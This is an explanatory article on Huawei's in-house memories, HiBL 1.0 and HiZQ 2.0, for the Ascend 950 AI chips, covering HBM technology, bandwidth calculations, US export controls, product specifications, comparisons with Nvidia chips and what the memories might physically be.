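# Huawei's in-house high-bandwidth memory: HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 for the Ascend 950

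## Why Huawei needed its own high-bandwidth memory

In September 2025, Huawei announced HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, two types of memory for its Ascend 950 line of AI processors. The Ascend 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, which is cheaper and slower than the HiZQ 2.0 used in the Ascend 950DT. Both replace high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in almost all AI chips for large data centres. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the supply of HBM, and US export controls have cut Chinese chip designers off from it since the end of 2024. Huawei has not named a producer for either memory or published a full technical description, so much of what outsiders know about them is inferred.

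### How HBM works

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer bonds several DRAM dies (single, unpackaged pieces of silicon) into a stack. To carry signals up and down the stack, it etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal, forming vertical wires called through-silicon vias, or TSVs. It then removes silicon from the back of the wafer, by grinding and a second etch, until the ends of the vias are exposed and the next die can make contact with them.

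The finished stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the interposer as usually a passive silicon die with dense copper routing. It is needed because thousands of very short, closely spaced wires must connect the memory to the processor, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry lines that fine.

The width of that link explains most of HBM's speed. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write per second, follows from a simple formula:

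bandwidth (GB/s) = interface width (bits) × pin rate (Gb/s) ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth is the interface width (the number of data lines) times the pin rate (the number of bits each line carries per second), divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. One stack of HBM3, a generation that reached the market in 2022, has 1,024 data lines running at 6.4 Gb/s each, which gives 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 GB/s. A standard DDR5 module in a desktop computer can run its lines at the same rate, but it has only 64 of them and so reaches 51 GB/s. AI chips increase the advantage by using several HBM stacks, such as the eight in Nvidia's Blackwell processor.

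### Why bandwidth matters more for some work than for other work

A language model answers a request in two stages that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It reads each of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory and applies it to every token, or word fragment, in the prompt. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

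A rough calculation for Nvidia's B300 shows how much the two stages differ. Epoch AI lists the chip at 13.5 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it can perform about 1,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs a multiplication and an addition per token, so each byte of weights requires four operations per token. A prompt of 4,000 tokens therefore requires 16,000 operations per byte, and arithmetic is the limit. Decode for a single user requires only four, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time while they wait for memory. Operators can reduce this idle time by decoding for many users together, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. However, it still has to read a separate KV cache for each user.

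Slow memory therefore reduces a chip's performance only slightly in prefill but a lot in decode. Huawei accordingly designed two versions of the Ascend 950, the PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the DT for decode and training.

### Three suppliers

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, their shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. The three companies account for the whole market after rounding, so any Chinese supplier's share was too small to show. Over the same year, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, increased its share of the overall DRAM market from 4% to 10%. China could therefore make ordinary memory in quantity well before it could make much HBM.

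### The US rule of December 2024

A supply this concentrated is easy to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, did so through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS observed that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and said it aimed "to slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production".

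BIS defines controlled HBM by its memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a stack or package in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. Anything above 2 GB/s per mm² needs a licence for export to China. To stay below that threshold, an HBM3 stack at 819 GB/s would have to cover more than 410 mm², about the size of one of the two compute dies in the Ascend 950. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. It chose density over plain bandwidth because a chip designer could get round a bandwidth limit by using a larger number of smaller stacks. The control applies whether or not the memory follows industry standards, so it also covers custom memory above the threshold.

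The control applies to loose HBM stacks. HBM that has been packaged with a processor falls under the separate US controls on AI chips. By default, BIS denies licences for loose stacks bound for China, unless the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement also covers deliveries to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

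A narrow licence exception covers HBM with a density below 3.3 GB/s per mm², and only exporters based in the United States or certain allied countries can use it. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. If the packaging firm is not from one of these countries, it must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks in them. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must stop shipping until it has explained the discrepancy or, failing that, reported it to BIS. The finished chip must also stay below the performance thresholds for controlled AI processors, which rules out the Ascend line regardless of the memory it uses.

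Two of the three suppliers are Korean, so a rule limited to American exports would have achieved little. BIS reached them through its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Chip factories find this hard to avoid because American tools are so common that, as BIS reports in the same document, one can presume any integrated circuit has passed through at least one of them.

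The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions.

### Limits on making HBM in China

In its December rule, BIS also added controls on the etching tools that create TSVs, specifically those that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns per minute and with less than 2% variation. BIS chose the speed and uniformity figures to cover equipment fit for high-volume manufacturing. A neighbouring entry covers the tools that expose the vias from the back of the wafer.

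Broader US rules limit what suppliers may send to any Chinese plant that makes "advanced-node" DRAM, a term BIS has redefined twice.

| Date of rule | DRAM counts as advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch (a measure of feature size) of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 µm², or a density above 0.288 Gb/mm² |
| January 2025 | a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², or a density above 0.20 Gb/mm², or more than 3,000 TSVs per die |

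BIS made the first change because a factory could greatly raise its memory density through better cell layouts or stacking without crossing the 18 nm line. The old definition also did not cover HBM. The second change, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), corrected the December figures, which came from a theoretical industry roadmap. Real 18 nm-class DRAM turned out to have larger cells than the roadmap predicted, so the looser figures brought in plants that the December rule had missed. BIS also extended its controls on foreign-made equipment to any plant in China that produces advanced logic or DRAM, whether or not the owner is on the Entity List, the US register of restricted companies.

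That provision mattered for CXMT, which was not on the list as of September 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought the equipment controls still had gaps. They wrote that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers, and that older bonding machines could do the work of restricted ones more slowly at little extra cost. If they are right, the controls did more to delay Chinese HBM than to prevent it.

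### Changes in 2026

Washington has revised its chip controls several times since, but none of the revisions below reopened the trade in HBM sold separately. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The change amended the licensing policy for finished processors, and the December 2024 rule had expressly excluded HBM stacks from that category. With BIS approval, a Chinese company may therefore obtain HBM that Nvidia has already mounted on an H200, but Huawei still cannot buy the same stacks for its own chips.

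The rule of 19 November 2026 deals mainly with Chinese customers who use AI chips remotely through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), its new data-centre control does not cover HBM. The rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. In September 2025, BIS also moved to extend its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027.

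The more consequential proposal for Chinese memory makers is the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would align allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment with those of the United States. This could close the Japanese route that Patel and colleagues describe. In the Korean press report *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, 고 (2026) expects the bill to slow CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC, and also to burden the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. The bill was still pending in early December 2026. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had just backed Dutch opposition to it at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

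### What Huawei used before

Huawei relied on foreign HBM until it had its own. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. Because the teardown identified the parts directly, it is some of the firmest evidence on Huawei's supply chain, but the quantities are much less certain.

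Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM by September 2025. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. Samsung had largely failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips and had stock to sell, and the press had been predicting the controls for months. The 13 million covers all routes and probably includes some stacks that arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe one scheme in which CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. The Samsung figure is therefore a better guide to what China held at the compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues also describe the rule as a control on anything more advanced than HBM2E, but the official threshold covered HBM2E too, which helps explain why Samsung hurried.

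They estimated that 13 million stacks would equip 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, at about eight stacks per chip. They expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, which would use more than 5 million stacks, and forecast that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that the stockpile would last somewhat longer. It calculates that the remaining stacks, together with HBM smuggled in during 2025, could support another 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and its model has the stockpile running out within that year. The two estimates differ only by months, and Huawei had to plan its memory supply years ahead.

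Memory had replaced processor dies as the constraint. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were available, but that Huawei would complete fewer than 1 million without more foreign HBM. Chinese negotiators seem to have shared this view. In the 2025 trade talks, they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

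The stockpiled HBM2E was also unsuitable for the next chip. The 910C gets 3.2 TB/s from eight stacks, or 400 GB/s from each, which is less than half of what one HBM3 stack delivers. Huawei would need ten such stacks to reach the 4 TB/s it promised for the 950DT, and Epoch AI judges that HBM2E fits neither that chip's architecture nor its capacity. Even a much larger stockpile would therefore have gone into making more 910Cs.

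## What Huawei has announced and listed for sale

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, introduced both memories in a keynote at the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 18 September 2025. The keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), set out a plan to make one compute die and package it with either memory. With HiBL 1.0, the die would become the Ascend 950PR, due in the first quarter of 2026; with HiZQ 2.0, it would become the 950DT, due in the fourth. Either chip would reach 1 petaflops (a quadrillion operations per second) in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. Xu called both memories "proprietary HBMs", although Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense.

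Xu described HiBL 1.0 as low-cost and "more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E", two advanced generations of standard HBM. He gave no price and did not say whether he meant cost per gigabyte, per unit of bandwidth or per finished system. HBM4E was still in development, so it had no market price for comparison. He argued that customers could reduce their total cost for prefill and recommendation by spending less on memory, without losing much performance. These systems can also keep some of their data in other tiers of memory, so the chip itself has to hold less.

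The 950's compute die reads either memory in blocks of 128 bytes, down from 512 in the previous generation. Smaller blocks waste less bandwidth in recommendation systems, which look up many small, scattered records. If each record is 128 bytes long, a 910C uses only a quarter of the data it reads, or 0.8 TB/s of its 3.2 TB/s. The 950PR could in principle use its full 1.6 TB/s, so it may perform better on this kind of work despite having half the nominal bandwidth.

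### The source of HiBL's figures

Xu said HiZQ 2.0 has a capacity of 144 GB and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, but the published text of his speech has no figures for HiBL 1.0. The commonly cited figures, 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s, appeared in coverage of the event. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* (2025) attributed them to Huawei, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* included them in a summary of the roadmap. The figures probably came from Xu's slides.

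Huawei has since published the same figures in a white paper on the Ascend 950's architecture, according to Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a reference page on the Ascend chips. HiBL's specifications are therefore as official as HiZQ's.

### The 950PR and the Atlas 350

Huawei met its schedule for the 950PR. Epoch AI reports that the chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and Lockwood dates the first sales of the Atlas 350, an accelerator card that uses the chip, to 20 March.

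The card has 112 GB of HiBL 1.0 instead of 128 GB. When the card launched, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) cited reports of 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and the market research firm TrendForce reported the same figure, citing a Chinese news site. Lockwood gives the same figure, citing Huawei's page for the card.

According to the white paper, Huawei offers the 950PR in two versions, one with 32 working cores and one with 28, and the reduction arises because the Atlas 350 uses the 28-core version. Chipmakers often sell versions with fewer working cores so that they can use dies with a few defects. The 28-core version has seven-eighths of the arithmetic speed, cache, memory capacity and bandwidth of the 32-core version, so the balance between arithmetic and memory is the same.

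### The 950DT and its 96 GB version

The 950DT has also reached customers, apparently a little ahead of schedule. In June 2026, WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that Huawei's cloud business would offer the chip that August. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes two clusters. Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch launched one in September, a liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 chips. The other began operating in the southern port of Shantou in mid-November and processes requests from customers abroad. ServerNews, which relies on the *South China Morning Post* for the Shantou project, does not give the chips' memory capacity in either cluster.

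Huawei's product pages list less memory per chip than Xu announced. Huawei lists the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, at 96 GB per chip and up to 4.0 TB/s. It lists the same figures for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a much larger system whose chips work together as one computer. The bandwidth must be per chip, since it is the same for an eight-chip server and a 64-chip cabinet. Neither page names the memory as HiZQ 2.0, but the bandwidth matches what Xu announced for it.

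According to Lockwood, Huawei specifies the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory, both at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei planned the 96 GB version and is not salvaging faulty 144 GB chips, because a chip that lost one of its four memory stacks would also drop to 3 TB/s. In its production model, Epoch AI assumes that every 950DT shipped in 2026 has 96 GB. The Shanghai cluster fits that assumption, as its liquid cooling and maximum size match the SuperPoD listing. It is unclear whether any customer has received the 144 GB version.

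The listed SuperPoD is also smaller than the one Xu described. He promised up to 8,192 chips with 1,152 TB of memory, or 144 GB per chip. The listed system has at most 1,024 chips with 96 GB each, for a total of 96 TB, a twelfth of what he promised. This may be only a first stage, since Huawei's design reaches 8,192 chips by linking eight groups of 1,024.

Huawei's performance figures also suggest that these systems use partly disabled compute dies. The Atlas 650E reaches 6.43 petaflops in FP8, or 0.80 per chip, which matches the white paper's figure for a die with 28 working cores. The SuperPoD's chips reach 0.92 petaflops each, the figure for 32 cores. Only a die with all 36 cores working reaches the 1 petaflops that Xu announced.

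### Comparison with Nvidia

HiZQ 2.0 roughly matches the memory on Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI points out that HiBL 1.0 has half the bandwidth of the imported memory on Huawei's 910C, although both provide 128 GB. The table uses each maker's maximum figures.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
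| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores (Atlas 350) | HiBL 1.0 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, as announced | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, as listed in systems | HiZQ 2.0 (presumed) | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

The H200 is the closest match for the 144 GB version of the 950DT. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* lists the H200's bandwidth as 4.89 TB/s, slightly above Nvidia's own figure of 4.8 TB/s. Epoch AI suggests comparing the 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which is not in the table. That card also has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth but uses GDDR7, a type of memory made for graphics cards.

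The 950DT compares better with the B300 once price is included. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so both provide 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT price is a guess, because no authoritative figure exists. Tom's Hardware relays a reported price of 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) for the Atlas 350 but advises caution about it. At that price, the card provides about 0.09 GB/s per dollar. The price covers the whole card, so it can't be used to test Xu's claim about HiBL directly, but it gives no sign that customers get cheaper bandwidth.

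### What the bandwidth means in use

With Xu's figure of 1 petaflops in FP8, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth for Huawei's two chips is:

- 950PR: 1,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 1.6 TB/s = 625 operations per byte
- 950DT: 1,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 4 TB/s = 250 operations per byte

An FP8 weight takes one byte and needs two operations per token. The 950PR must therefore apply each weight to about 313 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, and the 950DT to 125. A prompt of a few thousand tokens exceeds both numbers, so the 950DT's additional bandwidth helps little in prefill. In decode, an operator would have to serve about 313 users together to keep a 950PR's arithmetic units busy, even before counting the time spent reading KV caches.

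The products that Huawei lists have slower dies and so somewhat lower ratios, about 574 for the Atlas 350 and 201 for the chips in the Atlas 650E. The H100's ratio is 591, close to the 950PR's, and data centres use the H100 for both stages. By this measure the 950DT is the more unusual of Huawei's two chips, with slightly more bandwidth than an H100 but only about half the arithmetic throughput.

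The difference between the memories is easier to see in the speed of a single answer. Suppose that a model has 100 GB of weights and the chip must read all of them to produce each token:

- HiBL 1.0: 100 GB ÷ 1.6 TB/s = 62.5 ms per token, or at most 16 tokens per second
- HiZQ 2.0: 100 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 25 ms per token, or at most 40 tokens per second

These limits exclude the KV cache. A long conversation with 20 GB of cache would lower the HiZQ limit from 40 tokens per second to 33. The limits also assume that the model fits on one chip. A 144 GB 950DT could hold it, but a 96 GB one could not, and an Atlas 350 would have only 12 GB left for everything else. An operator could split the weights between two 96 GB chips, which would read their halves at the same time. That would raise the limit to 80 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips need to exchange results.

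Other techniques get around the limit. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. If such a model used a tenth of them, a 950DT would read 10 GB per token, and its memory bandwidth would allow 400 tokens per second. Some software drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together while reading the weights once. The limit also applies to each user separately, so a 950DT decoding for 40 users at once could produce up to 40 tokens per second for each, or 1,600 in total, as long as their KV caches stayed small.

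All of this relies on Huawei's own bandwidth figures, and real programs rarely reach the peak. On its page for the Atlas 650E, Huawei states that its arithmetic figures may be off by less than 1% in actual tests, but it makes no similar statement about memory. Epoch AI and Lockwood work from Huawei's specifications, and neither reports an independent measurement of HiBL 1.0 or HiZQ 2.0. Anyone with an Atlas 350 could easily measure HiBL's bandwidth by timing a program that copies large blocks of data, and some customers have probably done so since March.

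### The Ascend 960 and later chips

In 2025, Xu announced a single Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, with twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of the 950. The Ascend 970 would follow a year later with at least 1.5 times the bandwidth of the 960. Forrester gave more exact figures at the time, listing 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s for the 960, and 288 GB and 14.4 TB/s for the 970. Its bandwidth figure for the 960 is 2.4 times that of the 950DT, more than the doubling Xu announced.

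Huawei revised this plan at its September 2026 conference, splitting the 960 into DT and PR versions and bringing both forward (Shilov, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, 2026). It moved the 960DT up three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, a date that dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) also gives. The memory figures below are from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which took them from the British technology site The Register.

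| Chip | Planned release | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Lockwood could not trace the 960DT's 288 GB to a source, but the figure follows from Xu's 2025 speech. Xu promised 4,460 TB of memory for a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s, which is 288 GB per chip. Huawei therefore changed the 960DT's date but not its memory.

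The 960DT would have more memory bandwidth than the B300 but less than half as much as Rubin. The two 960s would also differ from each other more than the two 950s do. Both would double their predecessors' FP8 arithmetic to 2 petaflops, but the DT's bandwidth would be 2.4 times its predecessor's and the PR's only 1.5 times. The 960PR would therefore perform 833 operations per byte read and the 960DT 208, compared with 625 for the 950PR and 250 for the 950DT.

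ServerNews, citing online sources, says the 960DT will use a version of HiZQ. The 960DT's memory capacity will be worth checking when systems are listed, because Huawei announced 144 GB for the 950DT and then listed systems with 96 GB.

Huawei is also due to present a custom HBM design at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The title of Huawei's paper mentions neither HiZQ nor any Ascend chip, so it is unclear whether the design is meant for the 960DT.

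## What the two memories are physically

No public teardown of the Ascend 950PR or 950DT appears to exist that is comparable to the work of TechInsights (2025), a teardown firm that completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C in August 2025. A teardown is the surest way to identify a chip's memory, and would show how many dies each memory module contains, how the manufacturer joined them and perhaps who made them. Without one, outsiders have to rely on a purported image, Huawei's specifications and their own calculations.

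### The case that HiBL 1.0 is close to LPDDR

Epoch AI thinks HiBL 1.0 is probably not HBM and has more in common with LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops. Its most direct evidence is a purported image of the 950PR. The image shows two compute dies in the middle, with what look like I/O dies (which handle links to other chips) on either side. Large modules that seem to be memory lie above and below the compute dies, too far away to be HBM.

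The distance matters because HBM needs an interposer. Its wiring is too dense even for a package substrate (the small board under the dies), as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains. An LPDDR module has far fewer data lines, so an ordinary substrate can carry them over a longer distance.

This evidence depends on an image whose origin Epoch AI does not vouch for. Even if the image is genuine, the distance counts against a wide interface but not against stacked dies, because a stack with few data lines could also sit further away.

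Epoch AI also cites the 950PR's low bandwidth. LPDDR would explain that, but so would HBM with fewer or slower lines.

The supply argument is stronger. In early 2026, CXMT made meaningful amounts of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs that year. At eight HBM stacks per chip, it would have needed 6 million stacks, almost half as many as China had stockpiled from abroad. Ordinary HBM is therefore unlikely, but the shortage does not show what Huawei used instead.

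Prices also suggest that HiBL is much cheaper to make than HiZQ. In September 2026, Reuters' sources put the 950PR at more than 80,000 yuan per card and the 950DT at more than 250,000, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). The two chips share a compute die, so memory and packaging probably account for much of the price gap, though scarcity may also have raised the 950DT's price.

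Epoch AI says the 950PR's memory could be a custom DRAM or a hybrid of HBM and something simpler. If Huawei designed the chip around a single supplier, it had little reason to follow an industry standard. In its production estimates, however, Epoch AI calls the memory LPDDR without qualification, which its evidence doesn't justify.

Huawei has used LPDDR, the type of memory found in phones, in an AI inference card before. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12* lists up to 96 GB of LPDDR4X with 408 GB/s of bandwidth, shared between two processors. But Huawei labelled that memory LPDDR4X, whereas it describes HiBL as HBM.

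### The case for stacked dies

HiBL's 128 GB capacity also fits a conventional HBM layout of eight stacks, each with eight 2 GB dies. *HyperOffload* (2026), a paper on memory management for Ascend systems, notes that Huawei's earlier dual-die Ascend 910 had eight stacks. Dies of 2 GB (16 gigabits) are also common. SK Hynix used them in the 16 GB stacks of an Nvidia Grace Hopper chip (TechInsights, *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*), and CXMT makes a DDR5 die of the same capacity (TechInsights, *CXMT G4 16Gb DDR5 DRAM Process Analysis*).

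Capacity is weak evidence, though, because LPDDR packages also contain several stacked dies, usually connected by wires at their edges instead of TSVs. Eight 16 GB LPDDR packages could hold the same 64 dies.

The low bandwidth is a bigger problem for this reading. Eight standard stacks have 8,192 data lines in total, so each line would run at only 1.6 Gb/s, about half the rate in the 910C. It would be odd to pay for TSVs and an interposer and then run the memory so slowly. A custom stack with 256 lines instead of 1,024 makes more sense. Each line could run at 6.4 Gb/s, and the stack might not need an interposer, so it could look like the modules in Epoch AI's image.

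The two chips use the same compute die, which is one argument for a custom memory design. HBM and LPDDR need different interface circuits at the edge of the processor. If HiBL were standard LPDDR and HiZQ standard HBM, Huawei would have to put both kinds of circuit on every die and leave one idle, or add a separate die to translate. Building both memories around a single Huawei interface would avoid that. Huawei has not described the interface, so this is only an inference from which design would be more economical.

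### What HiBL's numbers can settle

The bandwidth figure cannot decide between these readings, because very different interfaces produce it.

| Data lines | Rate per line | Bandwidth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.6 Gb/s | 1.64 TB/s | About half the rate of the 910C's HBM2E |
| 2,048 | 6.4 Gb/s | 1.64 TB/s | Top standard rate of both HBM3 and LPDDR5 |
| 1,536 | 8.53 Gb/s | 1.64 TB/s | Top standard rate of LPDDR5X |

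All three round to Huawei's figure of 1.6 TB/s. Even a leaked pin rate might not be enough to identify the type of memory, since HBM3 and LPDDR5 have the same top rate of 6.4 Gb/s.

The 128 GB capacity is weak evidence against 1,536 data lines. A standard LPDDR5X die has 16 data lines, and 128 GB spread over 1,536 lines is 1.33 GB for every 16, which no combination of standard dies provides. The evidence is weak because some memory may be hidden from the user. Lockwood lists the Atlas 350's memory with error correction, which can take up part of the capacity. With 1.5 GB for every 16 lines, the chip would hold 144 GB, and reserving a ninth of that for error correction would leave exactly 128 GB.

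The Atlas 350 has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, instead of the full chip's 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s. If the full chip has eight modules of 16 GB and 0.2 TB/s each, leaving one unused gives exactly these figures. Sixteen modules of 8 GB with two unused would fit equally well.

But a missing memory module would not explain why the card's chip also has an eighth fewer cores and an eighth less cache. The compute die may consist of eight sections, each with its own cores, cache and memory connection, so that switching off one section also cuts off its module. However, Lockwood reports that Huawei specifies the same 4 TB/s for the 950DT whether it has 28, 32 or 36 working cores. Huawei can therefore disable cores on this die without losing memory bandwidth, and it may have chosen to cut the Atlas 350's memory to save money or to use packages with one bad module. The card makes eight equal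 groups of memory plausible, but it does not show whether they contain LPDDR or HBM.

### HiZQ 2.0

HiZQ 2.0 is easier to classify because Huawei's documentation gives the number of stacks, which is four for the 950DT, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the announced capacity and bandwidth by four gives 36 GB and 1 TB/s per stack.

On paper, this is the same as the memory in Nvidia's B300, which gets 288 GB and 8 TB/s from eight stacks. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found that Micron's version of that stack has twelve 24-gigabit (3 GB) DRAM dies on top of a base die, the logic layer that connects the stack to the processor. If HiZQ 2.0 has the same structure, the 950DT's memory falls short of the B300's only because it has half as many stacks.

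The 96 GB version has 24 GB per stack. Epoch AI infers that its stacks have eight 3 GB dies instead of twelve, which would be easier for a less experienced manufacturer. The bandwidth stays at 4 TB/s because it depends on the interface, which can be the same in a shorter stack. Twelve 2 GB dies would also make 24 GB, but the 36 GB stack would then need eighteen dies. A 3 GB die is the simpler explanation, and would mean that HiZQ uses a larger-capacity die than the 2 GB one suggested for HiBL.

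Speed is less certain. HBM3 and HBM3E stacks have 1,024 data lines, and on that width 1 TB/s requires:

1,000 GB/s × 8 ÷ 1,024 lines = 7.8 Gb/s per line

That is above the HBM3 standard's 6.4 Gb/s, at which four stacks would reach only 3.3 TB/s, so a HiZQ stack with a standard interface would have to be HBM3E or something close.

This conclusion does not hold if Huawei designed its own interface. Each line would need to carry only 3.9 Gb/s with 2,048 lines per stack, the width of HBM4, or just under 2 Gb/s with 4,096 lines. A manufacturer that could not reach HBM3E speeds could still produce HiZQ 2.0 if someone could make the denser wiring. The 7.8 Gb/s figure is therefore poor evidence that Chinese memory has caught up with HBM3E.

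In *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, the investor newsletter Convequity guesses that HiZQ has non-standard dimensions and a base die designed by Huawei. The same passage describes the 950PR's compute die as apparently a single piece, whereas Huawei says there are two. The guess is reasonable but adds little evidence.

### Hybrid bonding and Huawei's 2027 paper

The best evidence that Huawei designs memory itself is its custom HBM paper for the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco, whose organisers published a draft programme on 23 November 2026. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) reports that a team from Huawei's Shenzhen offices will give the talk on 16 February 2027. Only the title and the programme entry are public. Besides the 4,096 data lines, the title mentions 64 channels, built-in memory controllers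 and five wafers joined by hybrid bonding.

Manufacturers usually join the dies in an HBM stack with microbumps, which are tiny dots of solder. In hybrid bonding, they instead polish two surfaces until they are extremely flat, align them and join them directly, copper to copper and insulator to insulator, without solder. Copper pads can sit much closer together than microbumps, so more connections fit in the same area. The connections are also shorter, which can reduce delay and power use. But the process demands very flat surfaces, precise alignment and few defects, and good yields are harder to achieve with more layers, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) in China's *National Business Daily*.

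Huawei's title specifies wafer-on-wafer bonding, in which the manufacturer bonds whole wafers and then cuts them into stacks. One alignment joins hundreds of dies at once, but the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before bonding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of five-layer stacks will have five good dies, though spare circuits can make some of the rest usable.

The method suits a company under export controls. Epoch AI lists wafer-to-wafer bonding machines among the tools China can still import, although the tools that fill TSVs with metal are restricted. CXMT will also present research on wafer-to-wafer copper bonding at the same conference, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

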